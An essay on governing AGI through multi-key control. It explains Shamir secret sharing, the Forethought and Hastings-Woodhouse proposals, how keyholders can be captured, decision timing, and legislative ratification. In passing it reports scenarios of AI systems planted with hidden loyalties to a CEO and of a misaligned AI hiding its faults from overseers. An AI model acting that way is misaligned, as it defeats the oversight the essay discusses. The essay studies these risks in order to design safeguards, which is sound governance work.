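# Democratic checks on multi-key control of AGI

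## What multi-key control is and how keyholders can be captured

Multi-key control is an arrangement in which a dangerous action needs the consent of several people, offices or governments, so that nobody can take it alone. Banks use it for vaults, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. A few writers have proposed versions of it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, at least as well and more cheaply. One worry behind these proposals is that if a government or a group of allied governments builds AGI in a single project, whoever commands the project will command a workforce that no rival can match. A president or chief executive might use that workforce to hold power permanently. Requiring several people's consent makes this harder for one person acting alone, but it is less clear that it would hinder six who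 agreed to act together.

Democracies have long experience overseeing small groups with large powers, and five of their methods might also work for AGI keyholders: ratification, where a decision takes effect only once a legislature approves it; publication of how each member voted; term limits and rotation; recall, which removes office-holders before their terms end; and sortition, which chooses office-holders by lot, as with juries. Hardly anyone has worked out how to apply these methods to AGI, and most of the evidence about them comes from parliaments, central banks, juries and similar bodies.

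### Weights, keys and thresholds

A trained AI system is physically a very long list of numbers, called its model weights. Finding those numbers is extremely expensive, but once they exist, anyone with a usable copy and enough computers can run the system. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of the arrival of superhuman AI, puts the weights of one advanced system at about 2.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. It also describes a theft of the weights that takes under two hours. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so controlling an AGI largely means controlling the file that contains its weights.

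A keyholder is a person, office or government whose consent counts towards authorising a controlled action, such as starting a training run, unlocking the weights or releasing a system to the public. The threshold is the number of keyholders who must agree, usually written "k of n". Some keys are votes, which work as long as the people who operate the machines respect the result. Other keys are pieces of a cryptographic secret, which offer some protection even against people who would ignore a vote.

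Cutting a secret into pieces is an obvious but poor way to divide it. If the weights are encrypted and nine governments each hold a ninth of the key's digits, all nine must cooperate to unlock the file. Losing a single piece therefore locks it for ever, and every piece a thief obtains leaves fewer digits to guess. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a much better method, based on the fact from school geometry that it takes two points to fix a straight line.

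In a 2-of-3 scheme where the secret is 7, the dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret. The arithmetic wraps around after 10, as on a clock numbered 0 to 10, so 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. The three keyholders receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Any two of them can redraw the line and read off the secret. For example, the first two calculate 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which wraps around to 7.

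One keyholder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one line through that point, and because the dealer picked the slope at random, all eleven remain equally likely.

Higher thresholds need curves instead of lines. In general k points fix a curve of the form

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

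where s is the secret and the dealer picks the other coefficients at random. Any k shares restore s, and k − 1 shares leave every value of s as likely as it was before. Real schemes replace the eleven-hour clock with one that has an enormous prime number of hours. Extra computing power does not help a thief who holds too few shares, because those shares contain no information about the secret. (The encryption on the weights themselves comes with no such guarantee.)

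Secret sharing has limits that matter for AGI. Whoever deals the shares may see the whole secret. When enough keyholders combine their shares, the secret is reassembled on one machine, whose operator may be able to copy it. And if any k of n keyholders can authorise an action, any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing, so raising k makes abuse harder but obstruction easier.

### Three published arrangements

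The most concrete design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. The note is a work in progress, and Forethought expects to be wrong about many of the specifics. Nine democracies would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The chip industry depends on the other four: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The founders would ban frontier AI training outside the project, hire one or more AI companies to do the work and put half the computing power in the United States.

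The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and so settle most questions by itself. Forethought accepts this as necessary to make the project feasible. The United States would run the project from day to day, while other countries would have real influence over a few major decisions, including deploying a model, releasing its weights and limiting what values the developers may train into it. Each of these decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If it proves technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine founders agreed. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. For the same reason, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches.

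Under the voting rule, the United States can block any major decision, including the release of a model, because everyone else together has at most 48 per cent of the vote. But under the decryption rule, six of the eight other founders could unlock the weights without it.

The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix, which is the text governments would sign, has a larger problem. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but drops the separate consent of the founders, which is what makes those decisions multi-key. The United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, would need fewer than 15 more percentage points. It could get them from countries that buy into the 23 per cent of equity open to newcomers, without persuading any other founder. Votes follow equity, but companies that buy equity get no votes. If companies bought all 23 points and the votes attached to them lapsed, the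 United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass major decisions alone.

Forethought gives the shares to countries but does not say which office in each country would hold them. The holder could be a head of government, a minister, an intelligence agency, or perhaps an officer who answers to parliament. If heads of government hold the shares, six people can together unlock the weights, even if their legislatures object.

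Forethought replies to the charge that this is too few by arguing that each country in a coalition fears that the others will disempower it, so each will insist on checks. It adds that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so an arrangement that depends on the typical leader is safer than one that depends on whichever leader runs the front-runner. This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on the leaders deciding independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine leaders has one chance in ten of going along with an abuse. If they decide separately, the chance that six or more go along is about 1 in 16,000. If the five Five Eyes governments instead move as a bloc, with one chance in ten for the whole bloc, they need only one of the other four governments to join them. The chance is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 1 in 29. If all nine follow one leader, it is 1 in 10,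 and the other eight keys add no protection. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but thresholds in general protect much less as keyholders start to move together.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a purely American project under direct government control. A board of civilian technical experts would hold the keys, and an Act of Congress would make its decisions binding. Technical teams would have to argue to the board that it was safe to proceed at each of several checkpoints: before and after the main training run, before the first internal use of the model, and before each expansion of the model's access to systems or data. Approval would require a supermajority of the board, though a simple majority could decide reversible matters, such as changes to reporting requirements. Halting would be far easier than proceeding, since any member of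 the technical staff could stop a training run for a short period and the President could order a halt alone.

Hastings-Woodhouse does not fix the board's size but offers the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model. That board has up to five members, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three may belong to one party. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule requires four votes, so three members of one party could not approve an irreversible step alone. This safeguard is modest because the President still picks all five members.

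The board, however, is meant to address a different danger, which is AI that escapes human control or helps someone cause mass harm. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from the report's scope in a footnote. The board would judge whether a model is technically safe, and the wider policy establishment would decide what to use it for. This division is meant partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful, which is sensible, but it means that the decisions a would-be autocrat cares about most would not require the keys. The report's only provision for that case is a contingency plan against an "internal coup", which might call for an emergency shutdown or military force.

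The fictional scenario *AI 2027* describes, but does not recommend, an oversight committee for the leading AI company. In the gentler of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It then expands to 5–10 technology executives and 5–10 government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AIs' goals. Every member can read the logs of the others' dealings with the models, so that none can secretly get superhuman help in plotting against the rest. In September 2028 an opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AIs instead. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow, and most voters accept this.

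Kokotajlo and colleagues do not think such a committee could last. They argue that it must eventually either surrender its power to democratic institutions or use the AIs to subvert them, possibly after purging some of its own members. A later piece by the same team, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, calls the committee's extreme consolidation of power "a less-than-desirable component of that ending".

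None of these three arrangements applies any of the five democratic remedies to its keyholders. Under Forethought's plan, legislatures would presumably have to approve the founding treaty, but they would not ratify decisions made under it. The plan also has no published votes, term limits, recall or selection by lot. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal likewise has Congress create the board but gives it no say in the board's decisions. The only post that rotates is that of the staff member who carries out an order to pause, and the proposal has none of the other remedies. The fictional committee has none of the five either. The closest it comes to publication is its shared logs, which the public cannot read.

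### The oligarchy objection

The AI Futures Project has since turned from forecasting to advice. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, until 2040, and to spread power across more companies and countries. Later that month, the group's best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that spreading AI around is not enough, because the result might still be a kind of oligarchy: "a dozen CEOs and three presidents that get together".

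Kokotajlo was talking about many companies and countries that each have powerful AI, not a committee of keyholders. The objection also applies to keyholders, and is arguably stronger there, because they already meet and have a joint decision to make. His main remedy is to publish how companies train their AIs, so that outsiders can spot hidden loyalties. When asked whether that would stop a president who had decided to become a dictator, he said he did not think it was enough.

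*AI 2027* contains the best argument for having many keyholders rather than few. A larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. A divided group also cannot turn all the AIs to one purpose, which gives a legislature room to intervene if an insider raises the alarm. Both points assume that some of the keyholders stay honest.

### Four routes of capture

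Keyholders are captured when they come to serve themselves or a single leader, faction or company instead of the public. This can happen in at least four ways, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

The easiest way to capture keyholders is to choose loyal ones at the outset, which can be done legally. In *AI 2027*, the committee contains the President and several presidential allies, but few supporters of the opposition. If five keyholders all owe their posts to one person, they provide little more protection than a single key, however many of them must agree. Forethought's design resists this better than an American board would, because no leader appoints another country's keyholder.

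Even independent keyholders can be bribed or threatened once in office. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that committee members who objected to a seizure of power might be purged, or might settle for a smaller concession. They add that powerful people often have past misconduct to hide, and so have reason to fear sharing power more widely. In a small body, pressure on one member can change the outcome, since a 6–4 vote becomes a tie if one member of the majority switches sides. Governments can be pressured too. Forethought lists threats that allies could use to bring the United States into the project, such as withholding chip-making machines or closing their markets to American AI. The United States has its own means of pressure, and would need only five other governments to reach six founders.

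Keyholders can collude without any outside pressure if they see that they would do better by sharing control among themselves than by answering to the public. This is the oligarchy Kokotajlo described. A briber or a resentful victim may expose bribery, but willing partners in collusion have much less reason to talk. A high threshold helps only if enough keyholders refuse to join. Under a 6-of-9 rule, six governments can collude without the other three, because blocking them would take four.

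Finally, someone may bypass the keys without capturing any keyholders. A thief might copy the weights from a machine that is running them, or an insider might secretly train the AIs to obey one person. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario of the second kind, in which a chief executive plants hidden loyalties in the company's AIs before the government sets up its oversight committee. The AIs keep working for the chief executive while the committee votes on company decisions.

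## Sorting AGI decisions by how long they can wait

Some democratic checks are slow. A legislature may take weeks to ratify a decision, and a citizens' assembly may meet for months. Whether this delay matters depends on the decision. If a thief is copying the weights, a vote next week would come too late to stop the theft. But a government that wants to publish the weights can wait a year without much harm, and it can't take them back once they are out. Anyone designing a set of keys should therefore begin by listing the decisions the keys control and how long each one can wait.

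### Eight decisions and their time limits

Forethought and Hastings-Woodhouse sort decisions mainly by how many votes each one needs. The time limits below are rough judgements of how long keyholders could deliberate before the delay did serious damage, and they come from neither plan.

| Decision | What delay costs | Is an error reversible? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Harm that may grow by the minute | Usually, by restarting | Minutes |
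| Restart after a stop | Idle computers, interrupted services, ground lost to rivals | Not if the original danger remains | Days to two weeks |
| Larger training run | Idle computers, slower progress | Only if nobody steals the new system and it does not escape | Weeks |
| Wider internal use | Slower research | Partly: access can end, but its effects may remain | Days to weeks |
| Release of weights | Outsiders wait for the benefits | No | Months |
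| New values for a model | A known fault stays in place | Only while people can still detect the error and retrain | Weeks |
| Military use | Little for a new weapon, a great deal during an attack | Often not | Months for a new use; no time to vote during an attack |
| Change to the key rules | Very little | Perhaps not, if the winners can block a reversal | Months |

Most of these decisions are easy to sort, because the urgent ones can be reversed later. Military use is harder, because an AI that shoots down missiles may have seconds to act and an error may kill people. Keyholders cannot vote on each interception, so they can only decide beforehand what the system may do without asking them.

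Developers who discover that a model deceives its users will want to change its values at once by retraining it. But retraining is also how an insider would plant a secret loyalty, so a fast process for repairs would also make capture faster. One compromise is to let a few keyholders quickly restore an earlier approved version, but require the full threshold for any new version. Even this assumes that somebody notices the fault. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide the problem until hiding it no longer mattered.

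The decision to widen internal use may matter most to a would-be autocrat, even though it seems routine, because he needs the AIs to work for him but doesn't need to release them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that thieves could steal the weights of a model used only internally, and that its own developers could misuse it. A rule that covers only public release would address none of these risks.

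The rules governing the keys should be the hardest to change. If five of nine keyholders can lower the threshold from six to five, those five can do anything that was supposed to need six.

### How quickly small groups and large votes respond

Little evidence exists on how fast keyholders act in a real emergency, and the best of it comes from blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain. Financial services built on them hold large sums under software rules. When a thief exploits a flaw in the software, someone may have the power to pause the service or freeze the stolen money. Depending on the system, this power belongs to a fixed group of signers, a council with a limited mandate, or the users or operators, who decide by general vote.

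Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 exploits from 2016 to 2026. In 601 of them, an emergency power could in theory have helped. In 130 cases, someone used such a power. They could verify the timing, the outcome and who made the decision for 52 interventions.

| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
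| Fixed signers | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% |
| Delegated council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| General vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The times are about what one would expect. The slowest method has the highest success rate, but this doesn't show that it works best. The rate is an average over only five cases, which scored 100, 100, 100, 73 and 66 per cent, and most of them concern recovery after someone else had contained the damage.

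Sui, a blockchain from which a thief took $220 million in May 2025, shows how this happens. The network's operators first froze $162 million by refusing to process transactions from the thief's two addresses. A general vote, with 90.9 per cent of the stake in favour, then authorised an upgrade to recover the frozen money. The success table credits the vote, but without the freeze there would have been little money to recover. Elem and Talmon acknowledge this and describe the success of general votes as closer to legitimacy and recovery than to containment. Councils' lead over signers is also weak evidence, because it rests on nine cases and the two groups dealt with different kinds of emergency.

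The times are also measured from the first credible alert, so they leave out any period in which nobody noticed the attack. The 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge, which moves assets between blockchains, went undetected for six days. By then, signers who could act within thirty minutes would have been little help.

An AGI project would have the same difficulty, since technical staff would usually see trouble before any keyholder did. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Getting a warning to keyholders eight and a half hours sooner would help an emergency stop far more than replacing a council with faster signers, which saves perhaps 45 minutes.

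### When a slow vote is worth the delay

Elem and Talmon also offer a formula for choosing between the three arrangements. For an arrangement m and possible incidents h,

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σₕ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

CentralizationCost is the danger of giving someone the power at all, which exists even if no incident ever occurs. Pr[h] is the probability of an incident, Time is how long the arrangement takes to contain it, and DamageRate is the harm the incident does per hour until then. BlastRate is the disruption the intervention causes to everyone else.

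Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of an incident that does $1 billion of damage an hour. Each hour of delay then costs $100 million a year in expectation. Take half an hour for fixed signers, an hour and a quarter for a council and 72 hours for a general vote, and assume that all three interventions disrupt bystanders equally, so that BlastRate drops out of the comparison. The expected damage is:

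- signers: 0.5 × $100 million = $50 million
- council: 1.25 × $100 million = $125 million
- general vote: 72 × $100 million = $7.2 billion

The slow vote is better than the signers only if the signers' standing danger exceeds the vote's by more than $7.15 billion a year, and better than the council only if the council's exceeds the vote's by more than $7.075 billion a year. A council is much easier to justify over signers, since it needs to reduce the standing danger by only $75 million a year. This is roughly why Elem and Talmon call delegated councils the "sweet spot".

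A standing danger of $7 billion a year is enormous for a blockchain but may be rather small for AGI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a small group using its keys to end democratic government would be as bad as losing $100 trillion. The slow vote would then be better than relying on the signers if their power raised the yearly chance of this by more than about 1 in 14,000. Anyone who takes AI-assisted coups seriously will think the increase is larger than that.

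Each power over an AGI should be assessed separately, by weighing the danger of a group holding it against the harm of delay in using it. A group that can only switch systems off poses much less ongoing danger than one that can also switch them on, retrain them or release them. Delaying an emergency stop can also do serious harm, which favours a few keyholders who can act quickly over a general vote. The power to release weights is more dangerous to hold and delay does less harm, which favours requiring more keyholders to agree, even if that takes longer.

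The formula is a rough guide at best. Elem and Talmon themselves recommend treating its standing danger and disruption terms as "structured thinking tools" rather than as quantities anyone can measure confidently.

Two of its assumptions fit AGI badly. The first is that damage grows steadily until containment, but a theft of weights is complete once the thief has a usable copy. If that takes two hours, a 72-hour vote is no more harmful than a three-hour one, because both end too late to stop the theft. The second is that a pause causes a single shock, so a three-hour pause is no worse than a one-hour pause. For an AGI project, the harm from standing idle grows with every week that a rival keeps working.

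The averages are also unreliable, because fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80 per cent of the losses that emergency powers could have addressed. Expected damage therefore depends mostly on rare disasters, and for AGI the worst of these have never happened.

### How fast AI moves while keyholders deliberate

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

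If that trend continues, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete grows by about 2 per cent during a three-day vote, by 21 per cent in a month and tenfold in a year. Taking a few days to decide on a larger training run therefore makes very little difference. But a limit written a year ago and not revisited since would govern systems capable of tasks ten times as long as those the legislature had in mind.

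Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that charts such as METR's exaggerate what AI does in practice. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those OpenAI's models handle in its own research, and 41 times longer for Google. This is a good reason not to read the chart as a measure of everyday work, but it is less reassuring about the speed of progress inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

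Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Keyholders who depended on public reports would be in a worse position than METR, so they would need a legal right to see the data.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, gives a better sense of how much AI can now do in an hour. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents reached a solution 88 hours after the first agents started. A 72-hour vote called at the launch would have ended 16 hours before the solution. On a related problem, nearly 100 agents finished in about 50 hours, before such a vote would have closed.

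The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, or more than eight a second, so no committee could have followed the work by reading them. During the project, OpenAI also moved agents over from other problems, combined the findings of different groups and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. Under multi-key control, an approval given on the first day might not have covered the system running on the fourth. Approvals would need to specify the model version, the number of agents, the tools they may use and an expiry date.

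### Few keys to stop, many to proceed

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan makes stopping much easier than proceeding, and the formula supports this. A mistaken decision to proceed may be permanent, while stopping by mistake usually causes a delay. Blockchain services often follow the same pattern. At Liqwid, a lending service, one signature from the core team can halt part of the market within 5 to 15 minutes if its price data fail. A separate group needs four signatures to order a pause.

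The lending service Euler had no immediate override when a thief drained $197 million from it in March 2023. Negotiators eventually got the money back, but if an AGI's weights were stolen, they could not be recovered.

The obvious objection is sabotage, since a rival government would need to bribe or threaten only one person to halt the project. Even without a rival, if 100 staff members can each stop the work and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so wrongly each year, the chance of at least one false stop in a year is 63 per cent. MakerDAO, a large blockchain lender now called Sky, abandoned its emergency shutdown module. Elem and Talmon attribute this partly to the risk that someone would trigger it maliciously and partly to how immensely difficult it would be to unwind everyone's positions.

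How much harm a saboteur can do depends mainly on the rule for restarting the project. If one person can stop the project and six of nine keyholders must agree to restart it, then one saboteur and four stubborn keyholders can keep it shut indefinitely. They might also demand concessions in exchange for their consent. If the stop instead lapses after a day, captured keyholders can wait for it to end.

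A compromise would let one person stop the work for a day and let four of the nine keyholders extend the stop. If approvals already expired regularly, this would give those four little extra power, because four keyholders can block any renewal under a 6-of-9 rule. Each stop would also need a prompt inquiry, and anyone who stopped the work without good reason could lose the power to do it again. These details are inferences from the blockchain cases and the arithmetic of thresholds, and no AGI project has tried them.

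Stopping also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on the system. When operators halted the whole of BNB Chain during a theft in 2022, they suspended everyone else's transactions too. Switching off an AGI that ran hospitals or defended networks could do serious harm. Stopping only one model or one data centre would limit that harm. In Elem and Talmon's data, interventions aimed at particular accounts or features contained 43.5 per cent of the damage on average, against 40.4 per cent for broader ones, and were slightly faster. Narrow stops therefore seem to work at least as well as broad ones, though the difference is too small to show that they work better.

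Partial stops can leave gaps. In November 2025, Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours, yet 78.5 per cent of the funds were lost because the thief had another way to authorise transfers. A capable AI might also find such gaps. A partial stop could also be part of a coup, if a leader switched off the systems that courts and legislators used but left a private copy running. Stopping only some copies should therefore require more keys than stopping all of them.

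### Limits in advance and review afterwards

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that citizens' assemblies are badly placed to diagnose a technical incident, which needs speed, expertise and sometimes access to dangerous information. But they can decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. The same division of work would suit a legislature.

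An advance limit can be a fixed ceiling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty under which the United States, China and their partners would cap the size of training runs. Such a cap needs no judgement in the moment, so captured keyholders would find it harder to argue their way past it. But computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, since better methods can produce a more capable system from the same computers.

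Limits can also depend on what a system can do. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever computing power, adjusted for better methods, grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities. The level that triggers a report would be well below the level that triggers a pause, which would give a slow body time to act. If the relevant capability doubled every 3.6 months, a report at half the danger level would give 3.6 months' warning, and a report at a quarter of it would give a little over seven. Progress at twice the speed would halve both warning times. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that capabilities may jump, which could make the warning much shorter.

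Reviewing decisions afterwards is easier to arrange but is a weaker check. It deters keyholders only if the reviewers will still have power over them at the time of the review, which a successful coup would prevent. It is therefore a reasonable check on emergency stops and temporary permissions, but a poor one on releasing weights or changing the key rules.

Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which governments have renewed repeatedly since 1948, and recommend that emergency councils seek fresh authorisation at intervals. After the seven-member emergency group at StakeWise, a blockchain service, recovered $20.7 million in 2025, the team went further and called a vote on giving up the power it had just used.

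Expiry dates can do harm when they apply to the power to stop something. Balancer, a blockchain exchange, had put a time limit on its team's ability to pause each pool of money in an emergency. When a thief attacked in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools but not the older ones, whose time limit had passed. For AGI, expiry dates should apply to permission to proceed, not to the ability to stop.

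### What a deliberate slowdown would change

All these time limits assume that AI keeps advancing at about its present speed, but governments could choose to slow it. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its authors recommend but do not predict, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One of its authors told Axios that the plan, known as Plan A, would spread over "maybe a decade or so" what might otherwise happen in a single year. Development would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched top human experts, and could stay paused indefinitely if the safety problems remained unsolved.

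This would give slow bodies much more time to decide. Keyholders could spend months considering a larger training run without falling behind a rival, because the rival would face the same limits. A legislature's rules would stay relevant for longer. Restarting after a stop would also become a routine decision, since Kokotajlo expects developers to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence.

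Emergency stops would remain urgent. Kokotajlo describes AIs during the slowdown that think at 100 times human speed. Such an AI could do 50 hours of human thinking during a half-hour response, and 300 days' worth during a 72-hour vote.

Time limits should not depend on Plan A happening. The people who proposed it put the chance of it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now expect that without a substantial slowdown, a company will have AI researchers good enough to replace its human ones sometime in 2027. That would leave little time to set up a body that decides slowly, let alone to wait for its decisions.

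A slowdown could also fail halfway. Computing power would have kept growing in the meantime, so a renewed race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much. Plan A proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy, either through kill switches that the rival controls or by building them in third countries. This is an emergency stop with very few keys. Using few keys is justified elsewhere because the stop can be reversed, but nobody can restart a destroyed data centre. The sabotage objection is much stronger here than for an ordinary pause.

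The plan's final decision belongs at the opposite extreme. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes the plan's long-term aim as handing control to AIs that people are fairly sure have their interests at heart. The guessed date for this handover is 2040. People might never be able to reverse the decision, and under an indefinite pause they would have no deadline for making it, so it should need more consent than any other decision on the list.

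## Requiring the legislature to ratify a decision

Under a ratification rule, six of nine keyholders might agree to release an AGI's weights, but the release would remain unlawful until the legislature voted for it. A leader who had installed, bribed or frightened enough keyholders would also have to win a vote among several hundred legislators, including some who are rivals for the leader's office.

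A ratification vote suits only decisions that can wait weeks or months. None of the AGI plans described so far requires one, so the evidence comes from how legislatures have handled wars, arms sales, nuclear trade and a banking crisis.

### Which decisions need a vote

Requiring the legislature to ratify every decision would defeat the purpose of ratification. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board to approve each expansion of a model's access to systems or data, and in a busy project such requests could come every week. Legislators who had to vote on technical permissions that often would soon stop reading them. A workable list of decisions for the legislature might contain only the release of weights, changes to the key rules, each new kind of military use, and a ceiling on training runs. The keyholders could approve individual runs below that ceiling themselves.

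The wording of the trigger matters as much as the list. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report within 48 hours and to stop after 60 days, with up to 30 more to withdraw, unless Congress authorises the operation. But in 2011 the Obama administration kept American forces in the bombing of Libya past the sixtieth day, arguing that such a limited operation did not amount to "hostilities". In June the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, but it continued until October.

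If the law required a vote before any "strategic use" of a model, officials running an AGI project could likewise argue that a particular use wasn't strategic. They would have less room to argue if the trigger were something measurable, such as the number of operations in a training run or the combining of key shares to decrypt the weights.

### What happens if the legislature does nothing

In American law, whether Congress must approve a decision or may only object to it matters a great deal because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa ran out. The immigration authorities decided not to deport him, but in 1975 the House overruled them with a resolution of its own, as the law then allowed. The Supreme Court struck down that power by seven votes to two. It held that Congress can change people's legal rights only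 by making law, so both chambers must agree and the president must have the chance to veto the result. According to the dissent, nearly 200 statutes contained similar provisions.

Since *Chadha*, Congress can block an executive act only by passing a law against it. If the president vetoes that law, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him, so he can win with the support of 34 of the 100 senators. Both parties have held at least that many seats since 1967. Under a rule requiring Congress's approval, the president instead needs a majority in each chamber, and either chamber can stop him by doing nothing. *Chadha* permits this because the approval is itself a law, which the president will sign.

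Arms sales show how weak the power to object is. The president must notify Congress of a large sale, and Congress then has 30 days to object, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or another close ally. Congress has never blocked a sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling $265 million of missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed their resolution, and 66 senators voted to override him, one too few, so the sale went ahead. If the sale had needed Congress's approval, those first votes would easily have stopped it.

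The review did have some effect. Reagan had dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package to win votes, and presidents sometimes trim or withdraw a sale that is likely to meet opposition in Congress. But a few weeks of opposition in the Senate will not deter a leader who intends to seize power with an AGI.

| US procedure | If Congress does nothing | Time allowed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
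| War Powers Resolution | Forces must withdraw | 60 days, plus up to 30 | Presidents dispute what counts as hostilities |
| Large arms sales | The sale proceeds | 15 or 30 days | Congress has never blocked one this way |
| Nuclear agreements that meet every legal condition | The agreement takes effect | 90 days in session | Congress has never blocked one this way |
| Nuclear agreements that need an exemption | The agreement has no effect | No limit | Congress approved India's in 2008 |
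| Proposed law on first use of nuclear weapons | No first strike | No limit | Neither chamber has passed it |

The law on nuclear trade is probably the best model for AGI. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an agreement that meets every condition takes effect unless Congress objects, but Congress must approve an agreement if the president wants to waive a condition. India had tested nuclear weapons and did not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, so its agreement needed approval, which the House gave by 298 to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. An AGI law could likewise let training runs below a fixed ceiling proceed unless Congress objected, and require Congress to approve any above it.

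The nearest thing to a legislative key over a weapon is a bill that Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey first introduced in 2016. It would bar the president from ordering a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, but retaliation would need no vote. One objection is that a public debate would warn the target, which might then strike first. The same objection applies to some military uses of AGI, but hardly to releasing a model's weights, where nobody gains from surprise.

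Approval rules also let whoever controls one chamber hold back a decision until the president concedes something unrelated. This delay is tolerable for a release but not for an urgent repair to a model.

### Majorities, chambers and deadlines

If a simple majority is enough, a party that controls the whole legislature can ratify whatever its leader wants. A threshold of three-fifths or two-thirds would usually force the leader to find some votes among the opposition, but it would also let a smaller group block ratification. The United States Senate already works roughly like this, since most bills need 60 votes to end debate. A two-thirds threshold seems worth the risk of obstruction for a decision that nobody can reverse, such as handing control to AIs, but it is probably too high for an annual ceiling on training runs.

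A second chamber adds protection only when different people control it. Many countries have only one chamber, including South Korea and New Zealand, both among the nine founders in Forethought's plan for an international project. That project could count a country's consent only after its legislature had approved, so unlocking the weights would require six legislatures as well as six governments. Six legislatures are much harder to assemble in one room than six heads of government. But the decision would have to wait for the sixth legislature's approval, which could take a long time.

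Legislators often prefer not to vote on difficult questions, so some laws require a vote by a deadline. The Trade Act of 1974 required both chambers to vote on certain trade agreements within 90 days in session, without amendments. But each chamber controls its own rules and can suspend such deadlines. In April 2008 the House suspended the deadline for an agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until October 2011. In March 2025 the House's Republican majority decided that, for the rest of that session, no day would count towards the deadline for a vote on ending the emergency behind President Trump's new tariffs.

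Suspending the deadline for a guaranteed vote had opposite effects in the two cases. It held back the Colombia agreement, which needed Congress's approval, but protected the tariffs, which stood unless Congress objected. A guaranteed vote is useful, but it can't make up for a rule that lets a decision stand unless the legislature objects.

Deadlines should also run in calendar days. President Obama sent Congress a nuclear agreement with Russia in May 2010, and the 90-day review period took about seven months because only days in session counted.

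### Secret matters and what legislators know

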